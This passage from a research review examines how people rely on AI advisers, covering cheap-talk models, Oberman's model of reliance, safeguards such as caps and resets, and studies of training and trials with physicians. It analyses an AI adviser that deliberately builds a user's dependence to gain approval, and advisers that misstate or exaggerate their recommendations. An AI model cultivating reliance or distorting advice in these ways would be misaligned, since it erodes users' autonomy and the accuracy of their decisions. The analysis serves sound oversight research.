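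Developers can also leave the AI able to influence the person but ignore the effects of that influence when they score the AI. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate variables, which are easy to exploit and hard to write a reward for. They score each action as if the variable had developed as it would under some default behavior. In their toy example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 but a person is standing on it, and the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If developers score the agent as if the person were still in the way, it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

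For an adviser, the delicate variable would be the user's reliance on it. The method removes the adviser's incentive to increase reliance but doesn't prevent reliance from rising as a side effect. When Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. Reliance could also keep rising, since good advice tends to increase it. Developers would also need a model of how reliance would have changed under the default, because experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step.

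### When the person allows for the adviser's aims

A person who knows what an adviser is after can take that into account. Economists study this as strategic communication, and the classic model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the standard example, the right action *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows *x* and the person doesn't. She chooses an action *y*, and the losses are:

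person: (*y* − *x*)²

adviser: (*y* − *x* − *b*)²

The adviser's preferred action is always higher by *b* than the one the person deciding would prefer. Sending a message doesn't itself reduce the adviser's payoff, and the person can't check whether the message is true, so economists call these messages cheap talk.

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If she took reports at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then have to add more. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which interval *x* lies in. Here the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, and she responds with their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the adviser's ideal action is 0.4, halfway between her two responses, so it has no reason to misreport.

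Her average action is 0.5, the same as the average right action, so the adviser doesn't push her upward on average. Its bias only makes the advice vaguer, which hurts both of them. Her expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero if she knew *x*. With a person who reasons this well, the adviser would gain from being unable to exaggerate. Its expected loss is 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting *x* truthfully.

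*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is the right model for language models, because they write their advice after seeing the case and can't commit to a policy that others could verify. It cites laboratory studies in which people playing advisers revealed less as their interests diverged from those of the person deciding, but often still revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

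Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replace the rational adviser with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that favors messages that have earned high rewards before. The person always knows the algorithm's current policy and responds as well as she can. In simulations where the two had the same interests, the algorithm learned to deliver at least 98% of the possible benefit, even if its messages were meaningless at first.

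When the algorithm's reward favored higher actions, learning never settled. For many values of *x*, the algorithm kept switching to the message that stood for a higher value, and the person kept adjusting, so the meanings of the messages rotated. The advice was still informative, and on average both sides did better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. But the simulated person adapts instantly, and Calvano and colleagues expect worse communication if she learns more slowly than the algorithm, as many real users probably would.

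They also found that exaggeration doesn't require a conflict of interest. The algorithm sometimes sends random messages to explore, so a sensible person moves only part of the way toward what each message suggests. The algorithm can then learn to compensate by exaggerating.

### Correcting for a rival adviser

A second source of advice can have the same effect. In Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a client receives a recommendation from an adviser and may also consult a personal AI, such as ChatGPT, whose answer the adviser can predict. She takes a weighted average of her own estimate (weight 1), the recommendation (weight *w*ₐ) and, if she has it, the AI's answer (weight *w*ₚ).

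Let *g* be the decision the adviser is aiming for, *e* the client's own estimate, *s* the personal AI's answer and *p* the chance that she consults it. The adviser's best recommendation is:

*g* + (*g* − *e*)/*w*ₐ + Δ(*g* − *s*)

Δ = (1 + 1/*w*ₐ) × *pt* / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*), where *t* = *w*ₚ/(1 + *w*ₐ)

The second term offsets the client's own estimate and the third offsets the personal AI. Suppose the correct answer and the client's estimate are both 60, and the personal AI's estimate is 50. The client consults the personal AI half the time and gives it a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the adviser. Then Δ is 0.4 and the adviser should recommend 64. The client ends up at 62 without the personal AI and at 56 with it, for an average squared error of 10. If the adviser had recommended 60, the average squared error would have been 12.5.

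The adviser in this example is aiming for the correct answer but does better by misstating it. It would also gain from more trust. If the client gave its recommendation a weight of 3 instead of 1, the error would fall from 10 to about 3.8. That trust is valuable here because the adviser has a rival, the personal AI. Without the rival, the adviser could adjust its recommendation to produce exactly the decision it was aiming for, as long as the client gave it some weight. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser that can pay to increase its credibility.

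### Oberman's model: reliance that messages can raise

Oberman models an adviser that can change how much a person relies on it over time. The model challenges an old idea in AI safety, that an AI is safe if it can only answer questions, because people can always ignore it. Someone might start using an assistant for driving directions, find that it is usually right and stop checking. A year later, she is still free to ignore each instruction, but she follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone.

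In each round, the person acts as the message directs with probability *r*, her reliance, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

next *r* = (1 − δ)*r* + η(1 − *r*)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades (not the disagreement share from Amin and colleagues' model), and η is how strongly the message builds reliance. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. The factor 1 − *r* makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 100%.

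The adviser chooses between two kinds of message. Answering gives the most helpful reply and has an η of zero. Cultivating raises reliance but is slightly less useful, which costs *c* in immediate approval. The adviser's reward in each round is:

approval = quality of the message + α*r*

The term α*r* represents the extra approval an adviser gets from someone who already relies on it and so second-guesses it less. Later rewards count for less, with each round worth γ times as much as the one before, so an adviser with γ close to 1 is patient.

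#### The patience threshold

Assume that reliance doesn't fade. Starting from zero, one cultivating message costs *c* now and adds αη to the reward in every later round. All later rounds together are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so cultivating pays if:

αη × γ/(1 − γ) > *c*, which means γ > *c*/(*c* + αη)

With α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. A less patient adviser does best by always answering.

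At γ = 0.95, the later rounds are worth 19, so the adviser gives up 0.1 by sending the first cultivating message and gains 0.19 later. At reliance *r*, it gains only 0.19 × (1 − *r*) from another one, which falls to 0.1 when *r* is about 0.47. Reliance after *k* cultivating messages is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so the adviser takes 64 rounds to reach that level from zero. From then on, it only answers. It does all its cultivating first because reliance built early benefits it for more rounds.

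| γ | Reliance at which cultivation stops | Rounds of cultivation from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 47% | 64 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 229 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 459 |

The adviser's gain can be small compared with the change in the person's behavior. If an ordinary answer earns 1 and the discount factor is γ = 0.95, always answering is worth 20 in total, and the best strategy is worth about 21.2. The best strategy therefore gains the adviser 6% and raises the person's reliance from zero to 47%.

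#### What the person loses

In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. On her own, she always does the hard task. Both answering and cultivating direct her to the easy one, so the value she can count on falls to 1 − *r* per round, or about 0.53 after the 64 rounds. The example assumes that approval already conflicts with her real interests, since the message that earns the most approval directs her to the task she doesn't value.

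Oberman defines the power of the person who decides as the value she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. By this definition, she loses power even to an adviser that always recommends the hard task. She does the task every round, but she could no longer be sure of doing it if the advice changed. Someone who cares only about results would see no harm in this, though someone who thinks freedom means not being at another's mercy would object. Oberman's overall measure of disempowerment gives a helpful adviser credit for the results.

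### Why a check at deployment fails

Suppose a developer checks before launch that people rely very little on an adviser, and also requires that no single message change a person's behavior by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes the second test automatically, because if she follows advice 30% of the time, no message can change the probability of any action by more than 30 percentage points. This limit rises as her reliance grows.

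A fixed limit on how much each message can affect a person's decision would not solve the problem, because a message can build reliance even when it recommends what she would have done anyway. For example, a flattering reply that endorses her own plan might make her more likely to follow the next reply, which recommends something else.

Oberman proves that checking reliance at launch can't, by itself, guarantee any limit on later losses short of total loss, because some adviser would be patient enough to pass the check and later exceed the limit. This doesn't imply that losses will be large in every deployment. In the numerical example, a developer who knew that γ was below 0.909 could rule out any incentive to cultivate. Oberman therefore argues that safety evaluations should consider an AI's memory and the length of the relationship, as well as the AI's disposition. The proof covers only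 one-time checks, so it doesn't show how well repeated measurements of reliance would work.

### What caps and resets achieve

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level however the interaction goes. In the two-task example, a cap of 20% guarantees the person 0.8 per round. The cap doesn't remove the incentive, so a patient adviser would still cultivate reliance until it reached the cap. For general tasks, Oberman proves that a cap of *r̄* limits the loss of guaranteed value to *r̄*/(1 − γ)². Since the total value at stake is at most 1/(1 − γ), this bound is useful only if the cap is below 1 − γ, or 5% when γ = 0.95.

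A memory reset works differently. It returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, which may leave too little time for cultivation to pay off. In a session of *n* rounds at γ = 0.95, cultivating in the first round earns:

0.19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

The gain from cultivating, before subtracting its cost of 0.1, is 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so cultivating is worthwhile in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The change from 15 to 16 rounds is small because the adviser cultivates only once and reliance reaches 1%. In a 50-round session, the adviser would cultivate in the first 27 rounds and raise reliance to about 24%.

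The reset removes the adviser's motive to cultivate reliance but doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session. An adviser that cultivated reliance for some other reason could still raise it to 13% in 15 rounds, and higher if its messages were more persuasive or the person trusted it from the start.

In practice, wiping an AI's memory erases only what the AI has stored, whereas the reset in the model erases the person's reliance. A driver who has stopped checking directions won't necessarily start again because the assistant's memory was wiped, and an adviser whose training counted later sessions could still benefit from her reliance. The incentive disappears more reliably if training also scores each short session separately.

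Neither safeguard undoes the effects of past advice. In another of Oberman's examples, a person starts in a good situation, and an adviser keeps pushing her toward a bad one that she can never leave. Even if a cap holds her reliance at 5%, the chance that she is still in the good situation after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Resets don't prevent this either, because the adviser can rebuild some influence in each session.

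Caps and resets also don't restore lost skills. If the driver has forgotten how to find her way and then relies less on the assistant, she will make worse decisions than she did before she had it. Caps also block good advice along with bad, and resets erase memory that makes an assistant useful.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends on the assumption that approval rises with reliance. Oberman gives a reason for this assumption but doesn't measure the effect. If α is zero, the adviser never gains from cultivating. Halving α to 0.5 in the example raises the threshold from 0.909 to 0.952, so an adviser with γ = 0.95 would always answer. People who rely heavily on an adviser might also be angrier when it fails them, which would reduce α or even make it negative.

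An adviser rewarded for outcomes could have a similar incentive without an approval bonus. In the one-step formula, it gains *V*ₐ − *V*ₕ from each unit of reliance, and this difference can replace α. The difference is 0.05 correct decisions per case in the hundred cases. If a cultivating message reduces correct decisions by 0.1 and η is still 0.01, the threshold is about 0.995. The adviser would have to look ahead about 200 rounds, compared with 11 in the original example, so its incentive is much weaker.

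Fading reliance also weakens the incentive. The general threshold is *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)). If reliance fades by 5% per round, the threshold rises to 0.952. At 10% it reaches 1, so the adviser never gains from cultivating reliance, however patient it is. The model may therefore fit an assistant that people use all day better than one they consult occasionally.

Oberman also assumes that reliance depends on cultivation and never on the quality of the advice. This is a deliberate worst case, but it conflicts with the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which people's later choices depended on whether earlier advice had been right. If less useful messages also lowered people's trust, the adviser would lose more than *c* by cultivating, but could also raise reliance just by being right. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models people who learn from a tool's successes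 and from watching their peers. In this model, populations whose members follow nearly identical rules can end up well calibrated, collectively skeptical or collectively over-reliant. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that over-reliance can spread even if no adviser is trying to increase it.

#### People who reason from advice

The most questionable assumption in Oberman's model is that people either follow advice or ignore it. A driver told to turn left might instead infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who reasons from messages in this way can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who doesn't, so the calculated losses are upper limits for her. At full reliance, the two are equally powerless. It is an open question whether her guarantee falls steadily as reliance increases to that point.

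Crawford and Sobel's model makes the opposite assumption, that the person knows the adviser's bias and allows for it perfectly. An experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri suggests that real people do neither. In it, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications a grant program would receive. They made an initial forecast, saw recommendations labeled as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. When they saw both AIs' recommendations, they gave about a third of the weight to their own initial forecast and some to each AI's recommendation.

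Blending advice with one's own estimate limits the damage when the advice is bad. Suppose a recommendation is off by 10 and the person would have been right alone. Her squared error is 9 if she moves 30% of the way toward the recommendation, but it averages 30 if she follows it completely 30% of the time.

But blending doesn't protect her from an adviser that exaggerates, because a more extreme recommendation still moves the average. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri distorted the city AI's recommendation to offset an error in the personal AI's. Participants' final forecasts were more accurate on average than with undistorted advice, so they apparently didn't correct for the distortion. An adviser with another goal could use the same method to make their forecasts less accurate. Participants had little chance to learn the adviser's goal, and users of real AI advisers often don't know it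 either.

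## Whether people learn when to rely and act on what they learned

A course on where an AI fails improves people's decisions only if they draw the right lessons, recognize when those lessons apply, and act on them. In experiments, some people learned the right rules but made little use of them.

### Half the learners found the right rules

Mozannar and colleagues first tested their four-step lessons in 2021, on 150 crowdworkers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned 50 people to take nine lessons, 50 to study 18 examples from LIME, and 50 to receive no teaching. LIME is an older method that highlights the words behind an AI's answers, and the people who studied its examples didn't see how far each one generalized. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback and could hand any of them to a simulated AI, which was right on 7 and wrong on 8. The scores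 measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

| | Lessons | LIME examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions people answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share handed to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The other two groups had to decide from their lessons alone. Nine lessons may therefore have helped about as much as seeing the AI's answer, or neither may have helped much. We can't tell which from the scores, because the researchers didn't measure how well people did without the AI.

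The researchers also read the rules that the 50 people in the lesson group had written, without looking at their test scores. Half had worked out which topics the AI was good or bad at. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those with the right rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest.

The lesson may have caused this gap, or careful readers may have been better both at finding rules and at answering questions. The second explanation is better supported, because people with the right rules also did better on the questions they answered themselves, where a rule about the AI doesn't help anyone find the answer in a passage. They scored 73.9 on those questions, against 60.6 for the others, and this difference accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

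They also made little use of their rules. When they handed a question to the AI, it was right 53% of the time. Handing over questions at random would have given 47%, and the difference is within the margin of error. Someone who handed over only the 7 questions the AI could answer, and scored 60 on the other 8, would have scored about 79 overall.

People were randomly assigned to lessons or LIME, which gives better evidence that teaching matters. Of those given the lessons, 50% found the right rules, compared with 28% of those given LIME, and the lessons group scored 5 points higher overall. But even if finding the right rules raised a person's score by the full 9 points, 22 more people in every hundred finding them would raise the average by only about 2 points. The other 3 points must come from other differences between the two courses or from chance.

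### Traffic lights and exam questions

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used real AI models to test IntegrAI, which finds the rules automatically and states them in words. About 50 crowdworkers in each group judged 20 blurred photos or answered 15 exam questions per condition. Everyone read the card describing the AI, so the study measured only what the lessons and recommendations added to the card.

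| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Recommendations on the screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Simpler onboarding | 80.4% | – |

Of these ways of helping people use the AI, only onboarding for traffic lights produced a statistically significant gain. It also made people faster, at 5.9 seconds per photo instead of 7.8.

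The simpler onboarding gave people examples and feedback but no descriptions of regions. It did not raise accuracy significantly, so Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain from full onboarding came from more than familiarity with the task. But they compared each version only with no onboarding. The difference between the two versions is 2.2 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 5.9 points. The simpler version also took its regions from a different algorithm, so even a clear difference would not show whether the descriptions or the regions were responsible.

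People who had both onboarding and on-screen recommendations, such as "Ignore AI answer", were no more accurate on the photos than people who had onboarding alone, even though the recommendations should have made the rules easier to apply. They pressed the "Use AI" button on 67% of photos, compared with 26% after onboarding alone. On the exam questions, recommendations without onboarding added 6 seconds per question and lowered accuracy by 5 points, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10 after correction for the number of tests).

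Mozannar and colleagues suggest that onboarding didn't help with exam questions because the AI was 20 points more accurate than people and gave convincing explanations for its answers. The accuracy gap matters because people who ignore the AI have to fall back on their own answers, which were right only about half the time. The AI may do better than that even on subjects where it is unusually weak. Vague rules, a problem Stringham and colleagues suspect, could also have contributed.

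Following the rules more closely might not have raised accuracy on traffic lights much either. In a simulation with similar photos, always following ten IntegrAI rules gave an accuracy of about 82%. The trained participants reached 82.6%, so they may already have been near the limit of what such rules can achieve, although the simulation's settings differed somewhat from the experiment's.

### Knowing where a model fails

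Team accuracy is a poor measure of what people have learned, because someone can know that an AI will probably be wrong without knowing the right answer. Stringham and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people only whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. The researchers then taught participants the same rules that had failed to raise accuracy in the IntegrAI study and asked the questions again. Of the 20 participants, 18 got better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

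The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried crowdworkers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six gave answers that showed they understood the task. The study had no untaught group, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again.

Results also varied widely by subject. Success at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Nearly all the subjects that improved appeared by name in the rules. On the others, participants seem to have applied rules that didn't clearly fit.

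### Tutorials about one's own ability

People also need to know how good they are at the task. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial on this with 249 crowdworkers. Participants answered logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. Between two sets of six questions, some participants took the tutorial, which gave them four more questions with feedback and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

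Overall, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Among people who had overestimated their score on the first set, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. They did handle disagreements with the AI somewhat better. Among those who had underestimated their score, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made this group feel superior to the AI.

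Chance could produce the same pattern. Someone who gets lucky with her guesses on six questions is likely to have scored higher than she thinks, so she counts as an underestimator. She will probably do worse on the next six whether or not she takes a tutorial. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who didn't, and that comparison showed no benefit.

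### Doctors with training in AI

The most relevant trials of professionals took place in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

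Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all the harm came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were lower by about 28 points. Doctors given the flawed advice also had the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

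Twenty hours of general training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors for comparison.

An earlier trial has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. All of the doctors had taken AI training, so the difference measures the effect of access to the model rather than of the training. The model alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, which suggests that these doctors had not learned to recognize all of its good advice.

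Medical students show a similar weakness. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that the AI had changed their minds but couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped.

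### General literacy and repeated practice

A general course in how AI works may also fail to teach people to recognize when AI is persuading them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise in which people act out the training of a language model. The exercise raised their total score on an AI-literacy scale from 51.4 to 55.2, with the largest gain in knowledge of data. Their scores for recognizing AI persuasion and its influence were about the same as the control group's.

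A specific warning can have a large effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning roughly halved how far a persuasive chatbot shifted their political views. But every chatbot was trying to persuade, so general suspicion was enough. When an adviser is usually right, people need to doubt it only when it is wrong, and a warning like this doesn't identify those cases.

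The evidence on practice is more encouraging. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people got better over repeated trials at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They improved even when the researchers had inverted the AI's stated confidence, so that high confidence meant an answer was more likely to be wrong. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) found that novices who had AI help while learning to diagnose cancer were later better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect. Whether they also rejected wrong advice more often depended on how certain the AI had to be for the researchers to count its output as a cancer diagnosis.

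Practice may work better because people see many cases and don't have to put what they notice into words. But practice requires cases with known answers, and people in these two studies practiced on the same kind of task they were tested on.

### Why people don't follow rules they know

Forgetting can't explain the 2021 results, because participants' own rules stayed on the screen during the test. More likely, participants didn't recognize when their rules applied. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment by Gick and Holyoak (1983) as evidence that people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they know. Stringham and colleagues' participants had a related problem, because they saw a match where there was none. But recognition can't be the only obstacle, since on-screen recommendations remove the need to find a match and still did not help in the IntegrAI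 study.

When a course teaches people to ignore the AI on questions it often gets wrong, it is sometimes reasonable for them not to follow that rule. Suppose a person has no idea which of four answers is right, and she knows that the AI gets only 40% of such questions right. She should still take its answer, because a guess would be right only 25% of the time.

Effort is another reason. In the 2021 study, handing a question to the AI saved people from reading a passage. They received $6 for about 20 minutes of work, and unless their pay depended on their answers, they had little to lose by handing questions over, much less than a doctor who relies on AI advice.

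Advice can also persuade people to set aside a rule they have learned. Suppose a person has learned that a model is weak on statistics, then reads its fluent, specific explanation of why its answer to a statistics question is correct. Her rule covers only the average question, so she may decide that this one is an exception. Mozannar and colleagues' remark about convincing explanations fits this account, but nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes.

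### Whether the lessons last

The experiments on lessons and tutorials tested people in the same session as the teaching, so they don't show what people remember a month later. The closest evidence comes from training people to judge false claims. *Verification Learning Theory* reports that, in studies that measured how long such training lasts, the effects of corrections and of exposing people to weakened misinformation faded within weeks or months. But rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, learned in school or from a podcast, still helped a year later. Its theory is that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, which would favor courses with a lot of practice.

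#### When the model changes

Even a lesson that people remember perfectly can become harmful when the developer releases a better model. Suppose a user is right on 80% of all cases, and a course has taught her to ignore the AI on linear equations, which make up 20% of cases, so she accepts its answers only on the rest. If she still ignores the AI on linear equations after the release, the lesson will make her less accurate if the new model is more accurate than she is on them.

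| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on linear equations | 40% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the other 80 cases | 95% | 90% |
| AI alone | 84% | 91% |
| User who follows the old rule | 92% | 88% |

The AI has improved by 7 points, but she now does 4 points worse than before. She would do better if she had skipped the course and accepted every answer. Part of her loss comes from the outdated rule and part from new errors on cases where she had good reason to rely on the AI. Mozannar and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others on this trade-off between an AI's performance and its compatibility with what users have learned.

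Even switching between two models from the same family could make some lessons obsolete. On the school mathematics problems from the earlier comparison of GPT models, Stringham and colleagues found seven weak spots worth teaching for Claude 3 Sonnet and four for Claude 3 Opus. These counts measure how much a course would have to change, but not how quickly people would notice that their rules no longer worked.

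General lessons, such as checking an answer against a source, are more likely to remain useful after the model is updated. But the best onboarding result so far, on a task involving traffic lights, came from lessons about one specific model.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign professionals to no training, general AI literacy training, practice with feedback, or the same practice plus rules about the AI's weaknesses. The teacher would state the rules outright and check that everyone taught them could repeat them, so that knowing the right rule would no longer depend on ability. The researchers would use an AI whose weaknesses they had confirmed on separate cases, and the professionals would have to do better than the AI where it is weak.

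The test would then measure each step separately. Participants would state the rule, sort new cases by whether it applies, and make decisions while seeing the AI's advice. If they can sort the cases but still accept the wrong advice, better descriptions won't help. If they can't sort the cases, displays that flag the relevant ones are worth testing again, with better rules than those in the IntegrAI study.

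A study comparing two courses would also need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.2 points, if its results varied as much as those in the IntegrAI study.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a schedule for measuring what people retain. Participants would return for testing after 7 to 14 days, and again later if the aim is to support repeated professional use. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, would skip the immediate test, because taking it gives people practice. Participants would take all these tests without the AI, which would have to be available in a test of reliance.

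Before the last session, the researchers would switch half the participants to a newer AI model and tell only some of them about the change. They would compare everyone's accuracy with the accuracy of always accepting the new model's advice. If trained participants fall below that level and untrained ones don't, what the trained participants learned earlier is making them less accurate.

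## Whether the person's choice improves on the AI alone or on automatic routing

If people can't tell good advice from bad, letting them choose causes more errors than it prevents. In the hundred cases from earlier, if a clinician overrides the AI at random when they disagree, her overrides are correct only 40% of the time, so ten of them fix four decisions and spoil six. The clinic would do better to let the AI decide every case, which would also free her for other work. Or it could use a router, which would still draw on her knowledge but decide for her when to rely on the AI.

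### Teams compared with their best member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever party was better alone. The second comparison varied widely:

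| Experiments | Team compared with the better party |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly above zero) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, in which people alone judged about 55% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI alone about 73%, and the two together about 69%. For photos of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, people chose the right answer for about 60% of the reviews that only they or only the AI would have got right alone, while always following the AI would have been right for 69% of them. On the same assumption, people chose the right answer for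 about 86% of such photos.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this may reflect other features of those experiments.

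The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Both reviews also set a demanding standard, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Still, the gap remains even with more capable AI.

### Recent trials in medicine

In two trials, doctors using an AI also scored lower than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI. Doctors scored 85% with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

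Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, and those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 did so 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

Most of the shortfall seems to have come from rejecting good advice. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Of the 69 answers they first got right, only 1 became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. GPT-5 was probably right in some of those 69 cases too, so this is weaker evidence that doctors resist bad advice than it appears. Bad advice did considerable harm in the Pakistani trial with deliberately flawed recommendations.

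All these trials used written cases, which give doctors and AI much the same information and so remove one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved. Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Nairobi's clinics tested AI in ordinary care, where clinicians could examine their patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' freedom to reject advice helped or hurt.

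### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

The best-known argument for routing comes from a radiology experiment whose results first circulated in 2023. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored the radiologists against the pooled judgment of five experienced specialists. The AI, an image classifier much older than today's models, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

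Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, a tendency that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found in a separate experiment. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the AI had analyzed the same X-ray they had.

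Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and that a faint shadow raises the chance to 40%. The radiologist and the AI both notice the shadow and estimate 40%. The chance is still 40%, but a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence would calculate 64% and might order treatment. The researchers prove that counting the same evidence twice can make the AI's predictions harmful, while giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself.

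They then estimated the best way to assign cases to the AI or to radiologists based on the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should handle nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient, out of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's time costs.

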